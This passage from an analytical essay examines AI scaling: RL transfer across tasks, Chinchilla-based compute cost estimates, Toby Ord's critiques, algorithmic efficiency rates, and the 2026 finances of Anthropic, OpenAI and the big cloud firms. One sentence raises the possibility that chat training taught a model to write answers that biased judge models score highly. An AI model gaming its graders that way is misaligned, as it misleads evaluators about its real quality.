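If training on mathematics and code also improved everything else, developers would need few graders for other work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Where and What to Reward?*. In each run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts, changing only the prompts and the grader between runs. MATH500 tests mathematics, HumanEval tests code, and the two chat scores are the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's.

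| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, each with its own grader | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

On the chat tests AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, training on mathematics with checked answers gave 45% and 71%, respectively, of the gain that chat training gave. Another model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Training on chat improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems.

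The chat results call for caution because the starting model had little practice at answering requests, so some of the improvement is probably basic competence that any RL would teach. Models also did the judging, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found that the reward model Yin and colleagues used is highly susceptible to several biases. Chat training may partly have taught the model to write answers that such graders score highly. Length and formatting don't explain the gap, because the scores still differed, at 77.0 against 62.8, after Arena-Hard corrected for both.

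The evidence from a larger model is more encouraging. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-built tasks, which would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million at the prices above. Scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points. The study attributes the gains mainly to better habits in finishing work, not new knowledge, and such habits could plausibly help outside programming. But the training tasks were all agentic coding, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long projects, came from solving four more tasks out of 20.

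Others doubt that models can apply much of what they learn in training to other kinds of tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who argued in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them transfers less well than training on other tasks.

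Both sides could be right, because a model can learn general working habits from code and still lack the judgment to choose a good research question or business strategy. Testing that judgment directly requires experts, and the tests are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* notes that adding newer models to the evaluation gets harder over time, since the original experts are no longer available and a new group would give different scores.

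## How much does each further gain cost?

A developer with plenty of text and reliable graders still has to pay for compute, and the loss formula shows how much compute each further improvement requires.

### From loss to dollars

More compute can only reduce A/N^α + B/D^β, the part of the loss above E. This part is the reducible loss. When a developer divides compute optimally, its two terms stay in a fixed ratio, so N^α grows in proportion to D^β. Since compute C is proportional to ND, N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the reducible loss shrinks as C^(−γ), where:

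γ = αβ/(α + β)

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

| Fit | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.178 | 49 times |

With the original exponents, rounded to two decimals, the first answer is 91 instead of 49. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each exponent in their refit. Raising both exponents by that much lowers the 49 to about 40, and reducing both raises it to about 61.

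A Blackwell chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. The next table starts from Chinchilla and uses the refitted formula.

| Times halved | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.157 | 1.974 | $0.6 million |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 0.078 | 1.896 | $29 million |
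| 2 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 0.039 | 1.856 | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10^28 | 0.020 | 1.837 | $68 billion |

GPT-6 Astra's estimated 10^27 FLOP is close to the figure in the third row. The run in the last row would cost about 50 times as much as the one above it. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would also need about 480 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of all usable text. These prices assume 2022 training methods, and better methods have since lowered them a great deal.

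### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The three halvings together lower the total loss by only 7%, but a small fall in loss can reflect a large improvement at a particular task. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.0022.

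Long tasks magnify small improvements. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that errs on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%. With 500 steps, the same change raises success from 0.7% to 8%.

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding-AI startup Magic compared a model trained for roughly $0.5 million with one trained for roughly $4 million, using about ten times the compute. The larger model's loss was 9% lower on worked solutions to unseen mathematics problems. After a short stage of RL, the smaller model solved 31% of a private set of competition problems and the larger one solved 72%. Some of that difference may come from the RL itself, because Magic reports RL compute as a share of each model's pretraining compute, and an equal share would give the larger model about ten times as much.

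### What frontier models have cost

In 2024 Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimated that hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. If costs kept growing at their past rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

That projection looks about right. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That cost has roughly doubled every year since GPT-4 in 2023, rising about tenfold to hundreds of millions of dollars. GPT-6 Astra, released two months after Poleg's data ends, would have cost around $1 billion to train at $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. Magic's reported costs imply a price about 2.5 times higher, so the true cost could be well above $1 billion.

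The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

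The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The shares are uncertain, and leaving out MiniMax's video models would cut its share to about 12%. Still, developing a frontier model seems to take several times as much compute spending as its final training run. Followers can catch up cheaply partly because they can copy methods already known to work and skip many of the experiments.

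Developers also pay for inference, which means running models for users. Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 spending of about $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for training compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports of the company's projections.

Total compute budgets have grown faster than the cost of the largest run. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A $1 billion training run is 2% of that 2026 budget. Some of the growth in these budgets comes from serving more customers, who also bring in revenue.

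### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has made the most detailed case that scaling is becoming an inefficient way to improve AI. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he argues that AI has improved impressively per year but poorly for the resources used. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and in most fields people would expect 70 times the resources to produce a visible improvement.

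In the 2020 scaling law, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Ord calculates that halving the loss therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

That figure overstates the problem because it is the compute needed to halve the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, since 1.82 of it is irreducible. Ord also treats the bend in the Chinchilla paper's curve on a logarithmic chart as a sign of even worse scaling, but the irreducible loss alone would produce that bend, even if the reducible part followed a perfect power law. Ord's main point still holds, because halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute, which is a steep increase.

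He also explains that developers might rationally pay this cost because a model's value can rise much faster than its test scores. If 70 times the compute produced a model whose work was worth 100 times as much, the larger run would be the better investment, however small the change in loss. The early supporters of scaling also saw that training runs could grow thousands of times larger before a big company could no longer afford them.

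### Returns to reinforcement learning

A developer can also use extra compute for RL or to let the finished model reason for longer. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the two using charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. On the competition mathematics test AIME, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL compute.

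Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, where every token provides a correction.

Ord then estimates how much more RL compute it would take for RL alone to match the gain from a full GPT generation, which he counts as about 100 times the pretraining compute. Other researchers have found that scaling up pretraining by this much gives about the same gain as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, he concludes that it would take a million times as much RL compute.

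Early gains from RL nevertheless took little compute, because RL started from almost nothing. The table is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
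| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a further tenfold increase, and then an end to cheap gains from RL.

Whether another tenfold increase in RL saves money depends on how much people use the model. Ord estimates that ten times the RL gives the same performance with about a third of the reasoning tokens, which could cut inference costs by up to two-thirds. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on pretraining and another $1 billion on RL. Increasing RL tenfold would cost a further $9 billion, which the savings could cover if the developer would otherwise spend at least $13.5 billion running the model. That is conceivable for a company with a $50 billion compute budget. The next tenfold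 increase would cost $90 billion and require $135 billion of inference spending to break even.

Newer RL curves show steady gains, which are consistent with diminishing returns. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, trained without any earlier exposure to written-out reasoning. The model reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Its scores kept rising over thousands of RL steps, but the rise was log-linear, so each further gain of about the same size took a multiple of the compute already used.

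Magic's results are a better reason to doubt that Ord's exchange rates hold for every model. Its larger model scored above 90% on the 2026 AIME after RL that used only about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. Better pretraining may therefore greatly reduce the RL compute a developer needs to reach the same score.

Ord's evidence is also limited, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out. Most of it comes from one company's results on one kind of test, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts. The rapid progress of 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly at the same time, and the leading developers rarely say how much compute they use for RL.

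### The hourly cost of an AI agent

Longer reasoning raises the cost of every use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord therefore asks whether the time horizons METR measures are rising because of more spending on each task. He divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the time a person would need for it. If a model does a task for $20 that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

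Ord read these costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. On the chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs rose sharply near each model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of 1.5 hours. The models also fail half of the tasks at their horizon.

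Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, a new model might be able to do a task long before anyone could afford to use it for that task. He notes that the correlation was weak, the sample was small, and METR had estimated the costs of the expensive OpenAI models from the prices of o1.

The method also tends to overstate costs. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. Suppose an agent solves most two-hour tasks for $2, but its horizon reaches two hours only once the budget is high enough for it to solve a few eight-hour tasks at $40 each. Ord's method would give an hourly cost of $20, although a typical two-hour task costs $1 an hour. This error can vary between models, so the chart is weak evidence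 about the trend.

Running AI agents has also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

The main reply to Ord is that the price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling, which researchers usually express as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to train a model of that ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. A study of open-model prices found about a threefold reduction a year, after allowing for cheaper chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025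 that it was about fourfold.

More recent estimates are often higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the reduction at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from later stages of training. This is the rate for matching an ability that some model already has, which is easier than reaching it first because a follower can partly copy. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The pretraining estimates it collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, because few models have reliable compute figures and benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to show a trend.

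Magic makes one of the largest recent efficiency claims. It says its pretraining method is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open models, and that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic made these measurements itself, comparing loss on texts it selected, including its own code. It deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport.

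Some of the efficiency gains also depend on scaling. Earlier work estimated a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the remaining gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. In an example Epoch AI takes from the study, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

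This weakens Ord's claim that better algorithms lower the cost by a constant factor without improving how that cost scales. It also means that if developers stopped building larger models, part of the measured efficiency growth would stop too. But the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so their results may not hold for frontier models.

Using fewer operations doesn't always save money either. Microsoft AI tested a model design that was 3% more efficient than its chosen design in FLOP but 18% less efficient in training time, because the chips ran it more slowly. Microsoft AI also warns that the benefits of new methods often shrink as models grow, so it tests each change at several sizes.

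### The price of one halving after two years

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run today and wants to halve the reducible loss in two years. With the same methods and chips, the new run would need 49 times the compute and cost $49 billion.

If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, they cut it ninefold in two years, so the run needs only 5.4 times as much actual compute. If chips also do 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, an assumed rate, the price of compute nearly halves over two years and the run costs about $2.8 billion.

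| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Cost of the new run |
|---|---|
| None, cheaper chips only | $25 billion |
| 2-fold | $6.2 billion |
| 3-fold | $2.8 billion |
| 5-fold | $1.0 billion |
| 10-fold | $0.25 billion |

If the cost of the largest run keeps doubling every year, the developer will have $4 billion to spend. That is enough if the cost of reaching a given loss falls threefold a year, but not if it falls twofold. If it falls about fivefold a year, the developer could halve the reducible loss every two years without spending more on each run. Some measured rates are above fivefold and others are below it, so they don't show whether the cost of each halving is rising or falling.

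The table leaves out the cost of finding the better methods. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research compute as on its final training runs. If efficiency keeps improving only because research budgets keep growing, the final run can stay affordable while the full cost of each gain continues to rise.

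## Can revenue and borrowing pay for further scaling?

Developers must order chips and power years before they know what the resulting models will earn. Scaling continues only while somebody expects the next generation of models to earn enough to pay for its chips, electricity and interest on borrowed money.

Spending is still rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, as listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. By late October, the four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*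 (2026). That total, which Bloomberg compiled, includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

### What a year of spending has to earn

Suppose a company buys equipment for K dollars, pays interest at a yearly rate r, and can use the equipment for T years. To break even, it needs this much income a year, on top of running costs:

K·r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−T))

This is the formula for a mortgage payment. Chips and related gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The table applies the formula to the $740 billion planned for 2026, assuming that buildings last 20 years, a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion and electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour.

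| Useful life of chips | Interest rate | Income needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | $169 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $184 billion |
| 3 years | 7% | $250 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $266 billion |

Electricity accounts for only about $10 billion of each figure. How long the chips last matters much more than the interest rate, so a new chip that made old ones uneconomic after three years would be a bigger problem than higher interest rates.

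On the assumptions in the first row, paying for the equipment bought in 2025 and 2026 would take about $260 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, had combined revenue of $27 billion between July and September 2026, equivalent to $108 billion a year, and much of that goes on staff and other costs. This comparison overstates the gap, because the four companies also use their machines for search, advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products. But it gives an idea of how much AI revenue has to grow to pay for most of the equipment.

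### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed public accounts of a frontier developer are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, and in its later amendments.

The net losses in such accounts can mislead. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, as Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports. Most of its $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. The operating result, which leaves out such items, is more useful here. These are the figures for 2026, mainly from Tully and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*:

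| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per compute dollar | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | About $4.1 billion | About $1.2 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | Almost $10 billion | About $1.7 | −$0.6 billion |

The first compute figure is an inference. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes $9.7 billion of first-half spending as research compute, plus $2.4 billion for serving customers. Tully's quarterly figures leave room for only about $10.3 billion for the two combined, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole compute bill.

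On that reading, about three-quarters of Anthropic's compute went to research. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion against $16.3 billion of revenue, so revenue easily covered the cost of running existing models. It is still unclear whether it can also cover the cost of developing their successors.

Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating costs in the third quarter. Those costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit. The costs also included $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under long contracts. A premium of 13% on that compute would account for the entire operating loss.

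Anthropic's future bills are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If other costs stay at about $22 billion a year, Anthropic needs about $93 billion in revenue over those 12 months to break even. Revenue growth of 13% a quarter would be enough, and revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter.

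If revenue instead stayed at the third quarter's level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would spend about $257 billion more than it earned. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, and the sale and a parallel private placement added almost $118 billion. This money would cover existing commitments for nearly the whole period but leave nothing for new ones.

Revenue could also fall. Customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and as of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. Tully calculates that 70% of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. The rest includes a SpaceX deal worth $1.25 billion a month, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

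Dario Amodei has described the same problem from the buyer's side. If Anthropic orders too little compute, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, revenue may not cover the bills. He said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. The 13% requirement is consistent with that plan, though it doesn't include compute that Anthropic hasn't ordered yet.

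### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so it spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned, compared with Anthropic's $1.03. Both companies' losses include the shares they gave employees as pay.

Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss differ for the same reason as reports of Anthropic's. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the gap between revenue and spending, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives a total loss of about $38.5 billion. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion explains $21 billion of that total, so the other $17.5 billion must come from outside ordinary operations.

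Cash burn, the amount by which cash spending exceeds cash income, matters most for a company's survival. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had earlier forecast $25 billion and $57 billion, according to 史's *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026). The total for the two years has therefore risen only slightly, from $82 billion to $85 billion.

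That depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to $105 billion in 2027, a forecast reported by Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Together with the expected burn, it implies cash spending of about $145 billion. If spending did not change, lower revenue would have these effects:

| Revenue in 2027 | Multiple of 2026 revenue | Cash burn |
|---|---|---|
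| $105 billion | 3.0 | $40 billion |
| $70 billion | 2.0 | $75 billion |
| $50 billion | 1.4 | $95 billion |

The last row is closest to the current trend. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged since September and nearly 20% below plan, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). For OpenAI to earn $105 billion over 2027 from that starting point, its revenue would have to grow about 11% every month.

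OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could get through 2027 even in the worst of these cases, but it would then need a lot of new money to keep expanding.

OpenAI's compute plans have grown anyway. In February, it told investors it would spend about $600 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that an investor presentation had raised the figure to $856 billion by July, while *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) gives the new total as $750 billion by 2030. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had spoken of $1.4 trillion in October 2025, but that figure covered more kinds of infrastructure and ran to 2033, so the lower figure in February doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI had cut its plans.

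### Who lends the money

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their profits. Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses generate. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England warned that the borrowing adds to risks across the financial system and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

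Financing is circular when a supplier helps pay for its customer's purchases. In one arrangement that capefearadvisors describes, a special-purpose company borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's AI chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make those chips, guarantees $29 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would owe the lenders money for chips it had already counted as sold.

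Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay is income that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle expect to use to pay for their own data centres. Adding the developers' commitments to the cloud companies' $3 trillion would therefore count some of the same money twice. If one developer fell short on its payments, a cloud company would be left with debt and no tenant.

Borrowing can cover the years between building a data centre and earning money from it, but interest adds to the revenue the models must eventually generate. Some companies can raise money more easily than others. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive, and it has struggled to close a $20 billion share sale even after cutting the target from $30 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering, according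 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Does demand justify the spending?

The best evidence that revenue can help pay for further scaling is Anthropic's revenue, which was 12 times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year before. An increase that large suggests that customers found the models useful enough to extend them to more work, although trials of a new product could explain some of the sales. Anthropic was also short of compute and paid extra for capacity at short notice, which is further evidence of demand.

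The growth is also spread fairly widely across customers. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, compared with 950 a year earlier. But the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research site. If two or three of them built their own models or switched to a cheaper supplier, Anthropic's revenue would quickly suffer.

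Sceptics can point to OpenAI, whose sales have stalled despite a new flagship model. Radar Digital reports that people familiar with the company partly blame weak sales of GPT-6.2. Some of the stall may be due to competition rather than weak demand for AI, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to an average of $68 billion over the third quarter. That would reassure investors in the sector as a whole, but not investors in OpenAI. It also shows how easily customers switch providers, which will tend to push prices down.

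Research costs also rise with each generation, which is another reason for doubt. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute bill grew about 1.8-fold while revenue grew 1.5-fold. If both rates continued, compute would cost more than total revenue within three quarters. The expensive short-term rentals exaggerate that trend, but Anthropic expects revenue growth to slow.

The figures so far justify Anthropic's past spending better than they justify the sector's plans. Anthropic can meet its commitments with only moderate revenue growth, at least for a year. OpenAI's plans require faster growth than it is currently achieving, and the cloud companies need AI revenue well above the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

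### Lead times and physical shortages

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would soon slow even if investors remained optimistic. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase all at once, so they expand in steps and check the returns after each. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see those returns.

| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Typical wait |
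|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for new compute, and that these delays accumulate. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until around 2035.

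Spending has not slowed. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, and the four largest cloud companies planned to spend up to 80% more than in 2025. This may be partly because revenue grew while the data centres were still being built, so investors saw some return before construction finished. Companies also ordered several years of capacity at once. Ordering early shortens the wait between expansions, but a developer that overestimates demand is committed to paying for capacity it doesn't need.

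The argument applies most strongly to the largest projects, which are only beginning. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a $20 billion data centre in Georgia. The local utility will supply 3.2 gigawatts of power in stages between 2028 and 2032. If demand in 2027 is lower than expected, OpenAI and its lenders can still cut back on anything they haven't yet ordered for those years.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. That is about 200 times the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra. Such shortages usually make a project later or more expensive, as Anthropic's short-term rentals did, and rarely stop it. Long-term agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory-chip capacity, according to IDC estimates in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone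 could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026), and phone makers are paying more as a result.

Lengthening training runs will also stop adding to compute growth once runs reach the nine-month limit, probably in 2027. Epoch AI found that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If total training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would grow 3.2-fold a year without longer runs. To keep the old pace, developers would have to add chips faster.

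### What slower compute growth would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. Better algorithms also lengthen the horizon, but researchers need compute to find and test them, so the paper's model makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. If compute took twice as long to double, so would the horizon. Using OpenAI's compute projections at the time, the model predicted that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would suggest.

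The forecast's dates now look too late. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, and horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months instead of every six or seven. The model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research enough to offset slower compute growth. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because AI helps with research, which suggests that this omission matters. But AI researchers also need compute for their experiments, so a cut in compute could still slow them down.

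Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, expects pretraining compute to keep growing steadily until about 2028. He thinks the models of 2028 to 2030 could use 900 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, on systems drawing two gigawatts. After that he expects growth to slow unless AI companies' revenue reaches about a trillion dollars a year. With that much revenue, they could take one more step of similar size, perhaps by the mid-2030s, because chip factories would also need time to expand.

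A trillion dollars is about nine times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, the sector's revenue would pass a trillion dollars within a few years, but earlier in 2026 OpenAI forecast only a little over $280 billion for itself in 2030. The run Nesov describes would take a few times 10^28 FLOP, which is roughly the size at which a compute-optimal run would use up the stock of human text, by the central estimate. Money and text could therefore run short at about the same time.

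### A crash would not necessarily end scaling

Share prices can fall without cutting off money for training. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By early December they had lost all of that gain, and the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion at listing to $1.4 trillion. But Anthropic keeps the cash it raised, so a lower share price hurts mainly by reducing what its next share sale would raise.

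If a developer went bankrupt, creditors or cloud companies would rent its chips to someone else, probably at a lower price, and a competitor with money could then train a larger model for less. The bankruptcy would harm scaling by reducing future orders. OpenAI's plans make up a large part of expected demand for data centres, including 6 gigawatts from Oracle alone, so its failure could leave suppliers with unused capacity and make lenders refuse other projects for several years. The more the suppliers had borrowed, the longer the recovery would take.

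If chips were cheap and still nobody wanted to use them for a larger training run, that would be much better evidence of an economic limit than a falling share price. In December 2026 The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Demand may have weakened, or newer chips may have made older ones less valuable. Lower rental rates make the next run cheaper for developers. For companies that borrowed to buy the servers, they have the same effect as the shorter chip life in the first table, which raised the income needed by about half.

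## What happened after earlier claims that scaling had stalled?

The best-known early claim is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published by the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, accepted that some measures improved as models grew, but argued that those measures didn't capture comprehension and that scaling was already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules.

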